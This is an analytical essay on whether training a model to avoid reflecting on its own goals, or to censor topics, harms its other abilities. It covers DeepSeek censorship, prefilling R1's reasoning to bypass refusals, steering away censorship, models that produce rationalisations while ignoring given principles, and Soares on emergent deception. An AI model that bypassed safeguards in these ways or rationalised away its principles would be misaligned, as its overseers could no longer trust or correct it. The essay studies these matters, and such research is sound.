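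To close this gap, someone would have to start with one model and use the same training method to make several versions of it:

- one that avoids rechecking its work
- one that leaves out values that bear on a request
- one that avoids reflecting on its own goals
- one that avoids an unrelated subject that comes up about as often.

These versions and the original would then do the same long tasks, with enough room to finish. Some tasks would have a clear goal, and others would contain a conflict, like the seller's request for an honest report that leaves out the safety complaints. People would agree beforehand on what counts as a good result. The experimenters would also have to look inside the models to check that the blocked thoughts were gone, since DeepSeek's answers alone would have suggested that it never had them.

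The version that avoids an unrelated subject is included because, in Yu's control, a list of irrelevant words did as much harm as the reflection words. If the version that avoids goal reflection did worse than the unrelated-subject version on tasks with clear goals, over-blocking would be the likely cause. If it did worse only on tasks with conflicts, the model would be missing the reflection itself.

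Detecting a small loss would require a large test. Suppose the block changes the outcome of one task in ten, sometimes for the better, and lowers the overall success rate by two percentage points. An experiment would need about 2,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

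## Does training a model to avoid one topic damage its other abilities?

The experiment just described needs a model that avoids some subject unrelated to its goals. Several Chinese companies have already built models a bit like that. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and bans content that undermines national unity, so these models refuse, deflect or recite the official line on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Some of the companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can check whether the avoidance has harmed the models' other abilities.

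The avoidance is strong and quite specific. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those based on 50 factual claims critical of China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, an older model, gave significantly different answers from a mostly Western group of models on 100 questions about China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive American politics.

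### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) has the most alarming evidence of damage. It tested whether R1 writes worse code when a prompt mentions one of these subjects. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the published weights itself, so the filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and added a phrase to the instructions saying who the code was for, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". R1 did each task five times under each of 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no added phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code's security, and it was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person had also graded.

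R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

The added phrases have nothing to do with the programming, so a real effect would mean that something in R1's training on these subjects, perhaps the censorship, had affected unrelated work. But the number is uncertain because each version of the instructions produced only 250 responses. Even if the phrases had no effect, we would expect one or two of the 120 modified versions to show a rise this large by chance, assuming the responses are independent. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs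 and Tibet, but doesn't say what test it used or whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out particularly bad results, since it gives the 27% figure for one very specific scenario and no such figure for Tibet in general.

Part of the rise may also come from the words "industrial control system". Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives earlier figures from CrowdStrike, in which 22.8% of R1's code for such systems had flaws when the request named no group. If both figures come from the same set of prompts, naming Tibet adds only 4.4 points, or 11 responses out of 250, which could easily be chance. The earlier figures include a much bigger increase, to 42.1%, when the request named the Islamic State. But most developers train their models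 not to help that group, so that increase is weak evidence about Chinese censorship in particular.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It guesses that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour elsewhere. R1 would have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so behaves badly when a prompt contains them. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes other possibilities from the Washington Post, including deliberate sabotage and poorer training code from places like Tibet. A Slashdot commenter suggested that R1 wastes its reasoning on working out why the user brought up Falun Gong. If so, any irrelevant mention, such as one of Monty Python, might do the same harm.

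One finding counts against censorship as the cause. CrowdStrike says a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses is often even more biased than R1. But *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model censored 0.15% of 10,030 questions that R1 censors. If avoiding these subjects were the cause, a model that rarely avoids them shouldn't be more biased than R1. The smaller model could have picked up R1's negative associations without its refusals, though, so censorship could still be the cause.

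No independent replication is known to have succeeded, and at least one has failed. gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* reports no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, run five times each. The graders rated about 85% of the code insecure even without a trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. Switching to simpler yes-or-no grading did not change the result. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally, even when the instructions were extremely hostile to the Chinese government.

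The best of these checks used 282 prompts from an existing security test and found the flaws with a program instead of a language model. It found no noticeable difference, but if the true rates were 19% and 27%, a test of that size would miss the difference about a third of the time. CrowdStrike's result therefore remains unconfirmed, and I would put little weight on it as a measure of how much avoidance damages other abilities.

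### How R1 avoids a subject

R1 left its chain of thought empty on the questions Naseh and colleagues collected. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest. Direct questions seem to trigger this censorship, because the researchers saw none when they asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet.

R1 still has the knowledge it withholds. When its chain of thought was started for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary, it reasoned and answered in full on 97.86% of the questions.

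A block that works by skipping the reasoning can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes the same empty reasoning in the 70-billion-parameter version of R1. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions made it refuse only three, but one of those was about types of tea, which is not a censored topic.

Sometimes the block acts only after the model has reasoned about the topic. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics. On 72 of them, its reasoning discussed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. They used DeepSeek's own service, which may filter answers, but CrowdStrike saw something similar when running the raw weights. R1 would write a detailed technical plan for a Falun Gong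 request, then refuse. A block this late wastes computation but leaves the model's ability to reason intact.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which performs about as well as R1 on reasoning tests, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. The same model is much stricter on Alibaba's website, presumably because of an external filter. An external filter is the safest design for capability because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it also can't stop the model from thinking about the blocked topic.

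### Taking the censorship out

If censorship were impairing R1's other abilities, removing it should improve them. Perplexity, an American search company, trained a version called R1 1776 to remove the censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained R1 on factual, reasoned answers. The original model had censored its answers to about 85% of a set of sensitive questions, and the new one censored none.

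Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that its model, a version of R1 retrained to remove censorship, reasons as well as the original. The two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percent on three benchmarks. On AIME 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem. So the censorship wasn't continuously reducing R1's mathematical ability. The comparison can't rule out that the original training did permanent damage, which Perplexity's method might not repair, or that removing the censorship produced a small gain that the extra training cancelled out. The benchmarks also hardly cover the censored subjects.

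R1 1776 may have become less reliable than the original R1 on the censored subjects themselves. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 censored questions with answers they had managed to get from the original. One AI judge rated the original more factual 62.5% of the time, and another did so 58.2% of the time. One of R1 1776's answers described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a former Tiananmen student leader, which appears to be false.

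Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tried to remove censorship from four small models without any training. The method closely resembled the one Zhu and colleagues used to reduce reflection, but it subtracted the signal that distinguishes politically sensitive questions from matched harmless ones. Three of the models then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers and never confused one historical event with another. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, also stopped refusing, but only 1% of its responses were accurate. It named the wrong event in 39% of responses, replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, for example, and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the signal that triggers censorship.

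The intervention may exaggerate the entanglement. Subtracting the signal once removes it exactly, but on Qwen3-8B Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the signal, which reverses it and, above 2, also magnifies it. Even so, altering the model's safety direction produced no wrong events. The difference between models suggests that the damage from a block depends partly on how a particular network stores information, which a developer can't infer from the topic alone.

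### Putting censorship in

Naseh and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes much closer to a fair comparison. They trained several copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 1,000 reasoning examples and added between 0 and 30 examples of censored answers about Taiwan, all with empty reasoning. Thirty were enough to make the model censor 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. These are the copies' scores on three reasoning tests:

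| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

Naseh and colleagues describe performance as largely unaffected, which seems right. All six censored copies scored lower than the uncensored copy on MATH-500, by 1.8 to 4.6 points, but the drop was as large with one training example as with thirty, and the single uncensored copy's score may have been high by chance. On GPQA Diamond, five of the six censored copies scored higher than the uncensored copy and one tied.

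As the number of censored examples rose, the model censored more questions about other Chinese subjects. It also began to answer some questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, and the steady benchmark scores suggest that the habit did little harm on those tests. But the few dozen examples avoided Taiwan by skipping the reasoning, and the model learned to skip it on some other topics too.

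### Forgetting, filtering and refusing

Machine unlearning, another way to keep a model away from a subject, trains a finished model to fail at that subject while keeping its other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used it on a model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on questions related to biological weapons fell from 64% to 31% (guessing would get 25%), while its score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell only from 58% to 57%. But that MMLU average includes large losses on the virology and computer security questions, which are close to what the model was supposed to forget.

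Another method is to leave the subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models still lacked the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed material. But the models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. That would be a serious weakness in a block on goal reflection, because the seller's request already contains the conflict between honesty and helpfulness.

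Safety training can do much more damage. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. When the training examples contained a one-line thought followed by a refusal, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31%. With examples that contained fuller reasoning, it fell by only about 7%, but those examples left the model considerably less safe than the short ones did. Training on the short examples may have led the model to think briefly about everything, much as training on the Taiwan examples led Qwen to skip its reasoning on chemistry.

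Refusal training may also affect what models report about themselves, which is closer to goal reflection. In another introspection experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained to avoid refusing did better. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal direction associated with refusal in an open model, which then detected planted concepts far more often. Apparently the model already had this ability, but its tendency to refuse interfered with it.

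### Reasoning that defends the training

A model can also keep reasoning about a subject but do it badly. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B Instruct various preferences, such as choosing safe options over risky ones. They then gave it written principles that demanded the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly ignored the principles while producing arguments that it was following them.

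In one example, a model trained to avoid risk was instructed to pursue the highest potential payoff. It had to choose between a garden that might contain hidden treasure and a bamboo grove with a guaranteed but modest reward. It chose the grove, and its output described the certainty of finding something there as the highest potential reward. A model trained to take risks distorted the opposite instructions just as readily.

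The setup encouraged this somewhat, because the prompt had the model give its own view before considering the principles. Howe and Carroll found that the effect was weaker but still present without that step. The AI judge that scored the reasoning also seems to have raised many false alarms early in training. The experiment also differs from a block on reflection, which would penalise thoughts rather than reward choices.

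Still, it suggests a kind of damage that a benchmark could easily miss. Suppose training has taught the reporting agent never to conclude that one of its priorities should give way. Asked to check whether its report is honest, it might argue that leaving out the safety complaints is a kind of honesty. It would produce a fluent chain of thought and a bad report, and a developer looking for refusals or missing reasoning would find neither.

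### Which subjects are costly to avoid?

The clearest sign that avoiding a topic may damage a model's other abilities is overlap between the topic and the knowledge those abilities use. A model trained to recite the official line on Taiwan can still do algebra, which doesn't require knowledge of Taiwan. But a model that forgets much of its virology will become worse at medicine. A model's reflection on its own goals overlaps with more abilities than either topic does, since even interpreting a vague request can involve something close to it.

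The damage also depends on how often the blocked topic comes up in ordinary work. Censored models do well on mathematics tests partly because the tests never trigger the censorship. An agent on a long job might run into a conflict between its goals several times a day, so its block would have many more chances to interfere. The near-zero losses in the Taiwan experiment are therefore a reasonable guide to a block's effect only on tasks that don't trigger it.

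Developers can't change either of those facts, but they can choose what the model does instead of reflecting on its goals. Training it to replace reasoning with silence or a stock refusal seems to spread most easily to other subjects. Peng's results suggested that training it to return to its current subgoal should do less harm, although nobody has tested this for goal reflection.

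## Do people who avoid certain questions reason worse about others?

Psychologists have studied avoidance in people, with mixed results. Suppressing one memory can impair others. But people interpret numbers less accurately on a political question than similar people given the same numbers on a neutral one, which suggests that bad reasoning can be limited to a single subject. None of these experiments tested people who refuse to examine their own goals.

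### Forgetting the peacock

*Inducing amnesia through systemic suppression* (Hulbert, Henson and Anderson, 2016) provides the most striking evidence that avoidance does wider damage. Volunteers first learned pairs of words. They then saw one word from a pair at a time, with a cue either to recall its partner or to keep the partner out of mind. Between these trials, they saw photographs of objects in odd places, such as a peacock in a parking lot, and imagined how each object had got there. Later they saw each background again and tried to recall the object.

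The photographs were unrelated to the word pairs, but volunteers still recalled 42% fewer objects when a photograph came between two bouts of suppression than when it came between two bouts of recall. In a second experiment, where the test came a day later, the drop was 45%.

Both figures count only the second half of the session, because Hulbert and colleagues expected suppression to need practice. Across the experiments with an immediate recall test, the first half showed no reliable loss. The comparison may also exaggerate the damage, since recalling something could help people remember whatever appears near it. In a later experiment, a separate group repeated nonsense words and neither recalled nor suppressed anything. Volunteers who suppressed memories still did worse than this group. Those who recalled memories did slightly better, though that difference could be chance. Some of the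 42% therefore probably comes from recall helping memory rather than from suppression damaging it.

The volunteers seemed to think just as well while this was going on. They rated the photographs as quickly after suppression as after recall, and between trials they sorted digits into odd and even just as quickly and accurately. In another experiment they recognised individual items normally but were worse at remembering which question they had answered about each one. An agent with the same problem might do every step of the product report competently, then forget why it had discounted a batch of reviews.

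Hulbert and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the hippocampus, a brain region people need to form new memories of events. They argue that stopping recall reduces activity there, which disrupts any other memory forming at the time. In brain scans of 18 people, those with larger reductions forgot more context (a correlation of 0.55), although the average reduction just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. An extremely hard memory task did no harm when it replaced suppression, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the forgetting. Volunteers who avoided a memory by thinking of something else also showed no loss, while those who suppressed it directly recalled 25% fewer objects. A substitute thought had also helped the students trying not to think about white bears.

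*Inducing forgetting of unwanted memories through subliminal reactivation* reports a related effect in two experiments with 88 people in total. Suppressing a neutral memory weakened unrelated emotional memories that the experimenters had reactivated without the volunteers noticing. The effects were small to medium (Cohen's d between 0.26 and 0.47).

A language model has no hippocampus, so this mechanism can't carry over directly. But the damage seems to spread because the brain stops one memory by turning down a system that many memories share, and a model could have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues found that a vector for reflection taken from science questions also worked on mathematics, so a block that used such a vector would affect reflection on far more than goals.

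### Keeping a straight face

Richards and Gross (2000) found that people who hid their feelings while watching a film or a set of slides later remembered less of what they had seen than people who simply watched. Those who reinterpreted the slides to make them less upsetting, a technique called reappraisal, had no such loss. *Cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression strategies role in the emotion regulation* lists several later experiments that also found poorer memory in people who hid their emotions.

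But studies don't always find that hiding emotion impairs memory. In *Effects of Regulating Positive Emotions through Reappraisal and Suppression*, volunteers looked at neutral and mildly positive pictures while listening to unrelated abstract words. Hiding emotion had no significant effect on memory for either, only a trend towards remembering fewer words. Reappraisal, supposedly the less demanding strategy, did reduce memory for the words. Mildly positive pictures may not give people much emotion to hide, so this is a weak test. Still, memory for unrelated words is a better measure of whether the impairment extends to other tasks than memory for the film someone was watching.

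People who keep a straight face still have the feeling, so they are more like a model that thinks about its goals without writing the thoughts down than one that never has the thoughts. If the memory loss comes from the effort of monitoring their expressions, it is an effect of concealment, and a block that prevented the thoughts altogether might avoid it.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

There is also evidence that bad reasoning can stay confined to one subject. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. They told some that the experiment tested a skin cream, and others that it tested a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Both versions used the same numbers, chosen to mislead anyone who only glanced at them.

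A version from Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, shows how the trap works. It concerns whether German towns that loosened their rules on Muslim prayer rooms saw more support for extremism. Volunteers at first saw only the counts, without the percentages:

| Rules on prayer rooms | Towns where support rose | Towns where support fell | Share where support rose |
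|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened | 181 | 61 | 75% |
| Unchanged | 87 | 17 | 84% |

Support for extremism rose in a larger share of the towns that left their rules alone than of those that loosened them. Looser rules appear to increase support only because 181 is by far the largest number.

In Kahan's experiment, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% were right about the gun ban. Being good with numbers helped much more when the right answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that checking takes effort, so a liberal whose first impression is that gun bans increase crime keeps looking until he finds the mistake, but stops there if his first impression is that they reduce crime.

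This looks encouraging for developers who want a narrow block, because it suggests that an able reasoner can be unreliable on one subject and stay able elsewhere. However, each person saw only one version of the table, so the experiment doesn't show the same reader doing well on one and badly on the other. The skin cream group also had political commitments but wasn't asked about them. If having such commitments made people slightly worse at all reasoning, both groups would be equally affected, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect.

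The claim that numerate people are the most biased has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 Americans on five divisive issues. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the pattern was closer to the reverse of Kahan's. The bias was about 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, and the 2-point bias could easily be chance.

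Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier successful replication, six failures and three mixed results. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one of the failures was a convincing attempt at replication. Kahan and a co-author had also objected that the failures relied on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues met that objection by using a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable.

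Several studies have replicated the simpler finding that people do worse on political versions of the problem than on neutral ones. Gustafsson and colleagues also found that the bias shrank substantially when they added percentages to the table, but only slightly when they explained how to calculate them. People apparently rely on what they already believe when the right answer is hard to find. If models do the same, a protected belief would do the most harm on hard problems.

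These volunteers thought about the question they got wrong, so they are more like the models that Howe and Carroll trained to defend a preference than like a model that never starts thinking about a question.

### The chemist and the geologist

Many people can think of an excellent scientist who never examines one religious or political belief the way they would examine a laboratory result. Suppose a chemist believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old and refuses to question it. She might run a laboratory for forty years without the subject coming up, but a geologist with the same belief would run into it every week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it seems impossible to believe something and its opposite in full awareness. To keep her belief, the geologist would have to avoid thinking about it and the rocks together, which would be hard because her job is to date rocks.

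Examples like this can't show how much such avoidance usually harms reasoning. We hear about scientists who succeeded despite an unexamined belief, and not about people whose careers it damaged. Nobody can compare the chemist with a copy of herself who lacks the belief. It is also hard to tell from outside whether someone has refused to examine a belief or has examined it and kept it. Isaac Newton, for example, was deeply religious, but he studied the doctrine of the Trinity closely and rejected it. At most, the chemist's case shows that someone can shield one belief from scrutiny and still do excellent work on something else.

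### Why would self-deception evolve?

The fact that self-deception survived evolution doesn't show that it does little harm to reasoning. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that it survives because it helps people deceive others. Liars often give themselves away, but someone who believes their own false claim has nothing to hide. They also save the effort of keeping the truth and the lie apart, and others may punish them less if the claim turns out to be false. On this account, self-deception could seriously harm a person's judgement and still spread, as long as the social gains were larger.

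A later study gives the theory some support. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, researchers followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Overconfidence about athletic ability predicted greater popularity, but not better athletic performance or mental health. Overconfidence about intelligence didn't predict popularity, perhaps because these boys cared more about sport. The study was observational, so something else about the overconfident boys may have made them popular.

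Other researchers dispute the theory's account of what self-deception is for. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that it ignores the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive, and whether listeners believe self-deceivers at all. They suggest that people sometimes make self-deceptive claims to signal something to themselves, which would explain why the claims can sound like rituals. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, thinks that self-deception may benefit the individual directly, without any need to fool others. The Australian study is slight evidence against this, since the overconfident boys had no better mental health.

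In *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, a reply to an earlier version of Trivers's theory, Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind rather than an adaptation. A block that forms as a side effect of reinforcement learning could likewise persist without ever having been useful.

If von Hippel and Trivers are right, training could lead a model to avoid examining itself for a similar reason. A grader might find a model that can't detect a conflict in its goals more convincing than one that detects the conflict and hides it. This is speculation, and the effect would require training that rewards seeming sincere.

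### Reasons for not wanting to know

People also avoid information openly and on purpose. In a 2016 essay, *Homo Ignorans*, Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel classified their reasons. The essay opens with James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA. As Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance* recounts, he had his genome sequenced in 2007 but chose not to learn whether he carried a genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. *The calculus of ignorance* paraphrases their categories, which include regulating emotion, preserving suspense and improving performance. Hertwig and Engel also discuss strategic advantage, fairness and the need to manage too much information. Some of these reasons apply to a model's goals much better than others:

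| Reason for not knowing | Human example | Would it apply to a model's goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding distress or regret | Watson and Alzheimer's disease | Only if the model has something like distress |
| Keeping suspense or surprise | Not reading the last page of a novel first | Hardly |
| Performing better | Not reading reviews before going on stage | Yes, if reflection would distract it from the task |
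| Gaining a strategic advantage | Not asking how a colleague met a sales target | Yes, if someone rewards it for not knowing |
| Being fair | Marking exams without seeing the names | Rarely |
| Saving time and attention | Ignoring most of the day's news | Yes, if its goals are already clear enough |

Watson's choice probably did little harm to his reasoning. He knew exactly which fact he was avoiding, so he could leave that result unread and still think freely about the rest of his genome. An agent can't set aside its conclusion about honesty and helpfulness in the same way, because the conclusion doesn't exist until the agent has done the reasoning.

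### Where people and models differ

People have emotional and social reasons for avoidance that a model may lack. Kahan and colleagues point out that an ordinary person's mistaken belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate or on policy, but that person can lose trust, standing and even work by disagreeing with friends and neighbours. Avoidance may therefore serve that person better. An agent that misunderstands what its user wants produces a bad report, and it has no friends or neighbours whose approval it needs to keep, although training could create a similar incentive if graders penalise certain conclusions. Distress may also explain part of the harm that avoidance does in people, and that part would not occur in a model without distress.

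Ordinary life also rarely forces people to revisit their highest goals, as the commenter on Lucassen's essay observed. But an agent doing months of varied work for users with conflicting instructions would often need to clarify its own. Avoidance may therefore harm a model's capabilities more than we would guess from people who seem unharmed by it.

Reinforcement learning can adjust a model whenever avoidance lowers its reward, either by weakening the block or by teaching the model to work around it. People aren't retrained this way, so the chemist can keep her habit for her whole career even if it occasionally wastes an afternoon. A harmful habit that lasts decades in a person might therefore not survive training in a model. People can also arrange their lives around what they won't examine. Someone who believes in a young Earth can choose chemistry over geology, but an agent has to do whatever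 job its user gives it.

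## Can a block be narrow enough to cost almost nothing?

Much of the harm a block does to ordinary work would come from stopping useful thoughts by mistake, so a block that stopped only goal reflection might do very little harm. Developers could attempt this in three ways. A height limit lets an agent abandon any subgoal but keeps it from questioning its top-level goals. A subject filter stops thoughts about the agent's own goals in every setting. A situational block stops those thoughts only in certain settings, such as when the agent controls a company's bank accounts.

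### Quick about small mistakes, slow about big ones

Lucassen suggested a height limit in the comments on his 2024 essay, in reply to the commenter who regretted finishing a neuroscience degree. *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies* identifies that commenter as Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher. Gillen thought that failures are so frequent in hard work that it wasn't worth trying to train an AI to be unreflective, at least for large-scale thinking.

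Lucassen's answer depends on how long a model takes to realise that it has made a mistake. He writes this time as MTTR(n), where n is how far up the stack the mistake lies. Engineers use MTTR for the mean time a system takes to recover from a fault. Ideally the time would be short for every n. However, Lucassen argues that an agent can tolerate being slow to notice high-level mistakes if it notices low-level ones quickly enough. It would sometimes get badly stuck, but only because of a mistake it made long ago.

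Training for this might go as follows:

1. Write artificial tasks that spell out the agent's planning stack.
2. Put a deliberate mistake at a known level of the stack.
3. Reward the agent for noticing the mistake quickly, but use only mistakes a few levels above the current action.
4. Treat quick recovery from mistakes near the top as a dangerous capability, and don't train it.
5. If the finished agent gets stuck on a high-level mistake in harmless work, restart it.

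As a toy example, suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and takes 10 steps to notice each one, so it loses 1,000 steps. Training cuts the 10 steps to 5. With a height limit, though, the agent loses 400 steps to a mistake at the top, because someone has to see that it is stuck and restart it.

| Mistakes at the top, per 100 | Steps lost before training | After training, no limit | After training, with limit |
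|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 540 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 895 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,475 |

At one mistake in a hundred, the limited agent still does better than the untrained one, which is enough for Lucassen to show that it would be useful. The capability cost is larger than that comparison suggests, because the baseline for the cost is an identical agent without the limit, which loses only 500 steps. At five mistakes in a hundred, the limited agent does worse than the untrained one.

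How often an agent runs into the limit depends on how much goes wrong. If 1% of failures need a change at the top level, a project with $N$ failures meets at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

The chance of hitting the limit at least once is 18% for a project with 20 failures and 87% for one with 200. A developer who tested the limit on the smaller projects would see about four in five finish without hitting it, and could easily overlook a problem that affects most of the larger ones. The formula treats failures as independent, but one misunderstood goal would probably cause several failures in the same project, so the problem would be concentrated in fewer projects. Gillen's objection also suggests that the 1% itself would rise on harder work.

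The 400 steps should be the easiest number to reduce. If the agent stops after 50 fruitless steps and asks its user what to do, the loss at one top-level mistake per hundred falls from 895 steps to 545. In the product report, the agent would ask the seller whether it can include the safety complaints. To do this, it only has to notice that nothing it tries is working, which doesn't require examining its values. But the seller may well say no, and then the agent needs someone else to ask. In research that goes beyond what people know, there may be nobody who can answer.

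A height limit also requires the agent to know where the top is. Lucassen counts upwards from the current action. With a limit of three levels, an agent that is opening a review can reconsider anything from the sorting up to the user's request, but not "be helpful, harmless and honest". An agent that has just begun to judge the product is only two levels below that goal, so the same limit would let the agent reconsider it. In a project with twelve levels, the limit would stop the agent from reconsidering an approach four levels up that has nothing to do with its values.

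Counting goal levels down from the top would be better, but a network doesn't number its goals. Herd points out that only some sort of tag or status distinguishes a user's request from the subgoals an agent sets for itself. A height limit would depend on the agent respecting that tag even when doing so keeps it stuck.

The proposal is also in tension with Lucassen's own argument that stepping back generalises far because the same skill works at every level of the stack. If he is right, training an agent on low-level mistakes should also make it faster at noticing high-level ones, whether or not its developers want that. The experiment by Lucassen and colleagues can't settle this, because the models only had to go up one level. People abandon light switches much more readily than careers, which is still the best reason to hope that a narrow block could work.

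### The mound of dirt

Lucassen's story about an evil mastermind who makes him shovel dirt is about the choice between two ways of blocking a thought. The longer Lucassen digs, the more the job conflicts with his usual goals, and the harder it is to keep him from asking why he is doing it.

The mastermind could interfere with Lucassen's mind to prevent the question, but that risks also stopping him from taking water breaks. Or the mastermind could leave his mind alone and somehow select the outcomes in which Lucassen happens to keep digging. But someone who misses such an obvious thought for days is probably not thinking well about anything, so the selected outcomes increasingly contain a man whose mind has broken down and who digs badly as a result.

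A subject filter that discards forbidden continuations and samples again is selecting outcomes in the same way. Suppose that 2% of a model's continuations are muddled and never raise the forbidden question, and that the rest are sound and raise it with probability $h$. Among the continuations that pass the filter, the muddled share is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98\,(1-h)}$$

| Chance that sound reasoning raises the question | Average tries per accepted continuation | Accepted continuations that are muddled |
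|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 90% | 8 | 17% |
| 99% | 34 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 48 | 95% |

The filter does almost no harm when the forbidden question is unlikely to come up. But when nearly all sound reasoning leads to that question, the filter rejects dozens of attempts before one passes, and what passes is mostly nonsense. These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out sound ways of avoiding the question, such as asking the user. Still, it suggests that a subject filter could look harmless in tests and then fail badly on the few tasks where the goal itself is the problem. This would happen even if the filter never blocked an innocent thought by mistake, so detector errors would add to the harm.

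### Cutting one thought out of a general reasoner

Herd doubts that a brilliant general reasoner could keep a gap in its understanding of itself, because reasoning spreads easily. The reasoning an agent uses to work out what its user wants extends naturally to why it does what users want, and there are too many possible lines of reasoning for developers to provoke and penalise them all.

He does think training and safeguards might delay goal reflection, possibly long enough for a competent and still aligned agent to help people find a more durable solution. That standard is much easier to meet, because a block that only has to last for a generation or two of models doesn't have to keep capability losses small in far more capable ones.

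Nate Soares (2023) raises a more general version of Herd's doubt in *Deep Deceptiveness*, responding to people who expect that developers can simply train an AI not to deceive. He argues that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts that training can find and remove. If deceiving its operators would serve an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and developers have built the AI to be good at using such facts. The thinking habits it uses to do this are each innocent and useful on many other tasks. New combinations of these habits can let the AI exploit that fact even though training never rewarded anything deceptive.

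Soares grants that teaching an AI to flinch from specific thoughts of deception, or from whatever usually comes just before them, wouldn't seriously hinder its work. But he says that teaching it not to recombine useful habits in new ways would be "crippling", because much of intelligence consists of recombining them.

Applied to goal reflection, this means developers must choose between a block that barely reduces capability but eventually lets the reflection through in some other form, and one that holds but ruins the model. It also casts doubt on encouraging early results. Soares thinks that making a limited AI non-deceptive may look easy, but that this is little evidence about a more capable one. A test that found no loss of capability in a current model might likewise only show that the model wasn't yet able to put much pressure on the block.

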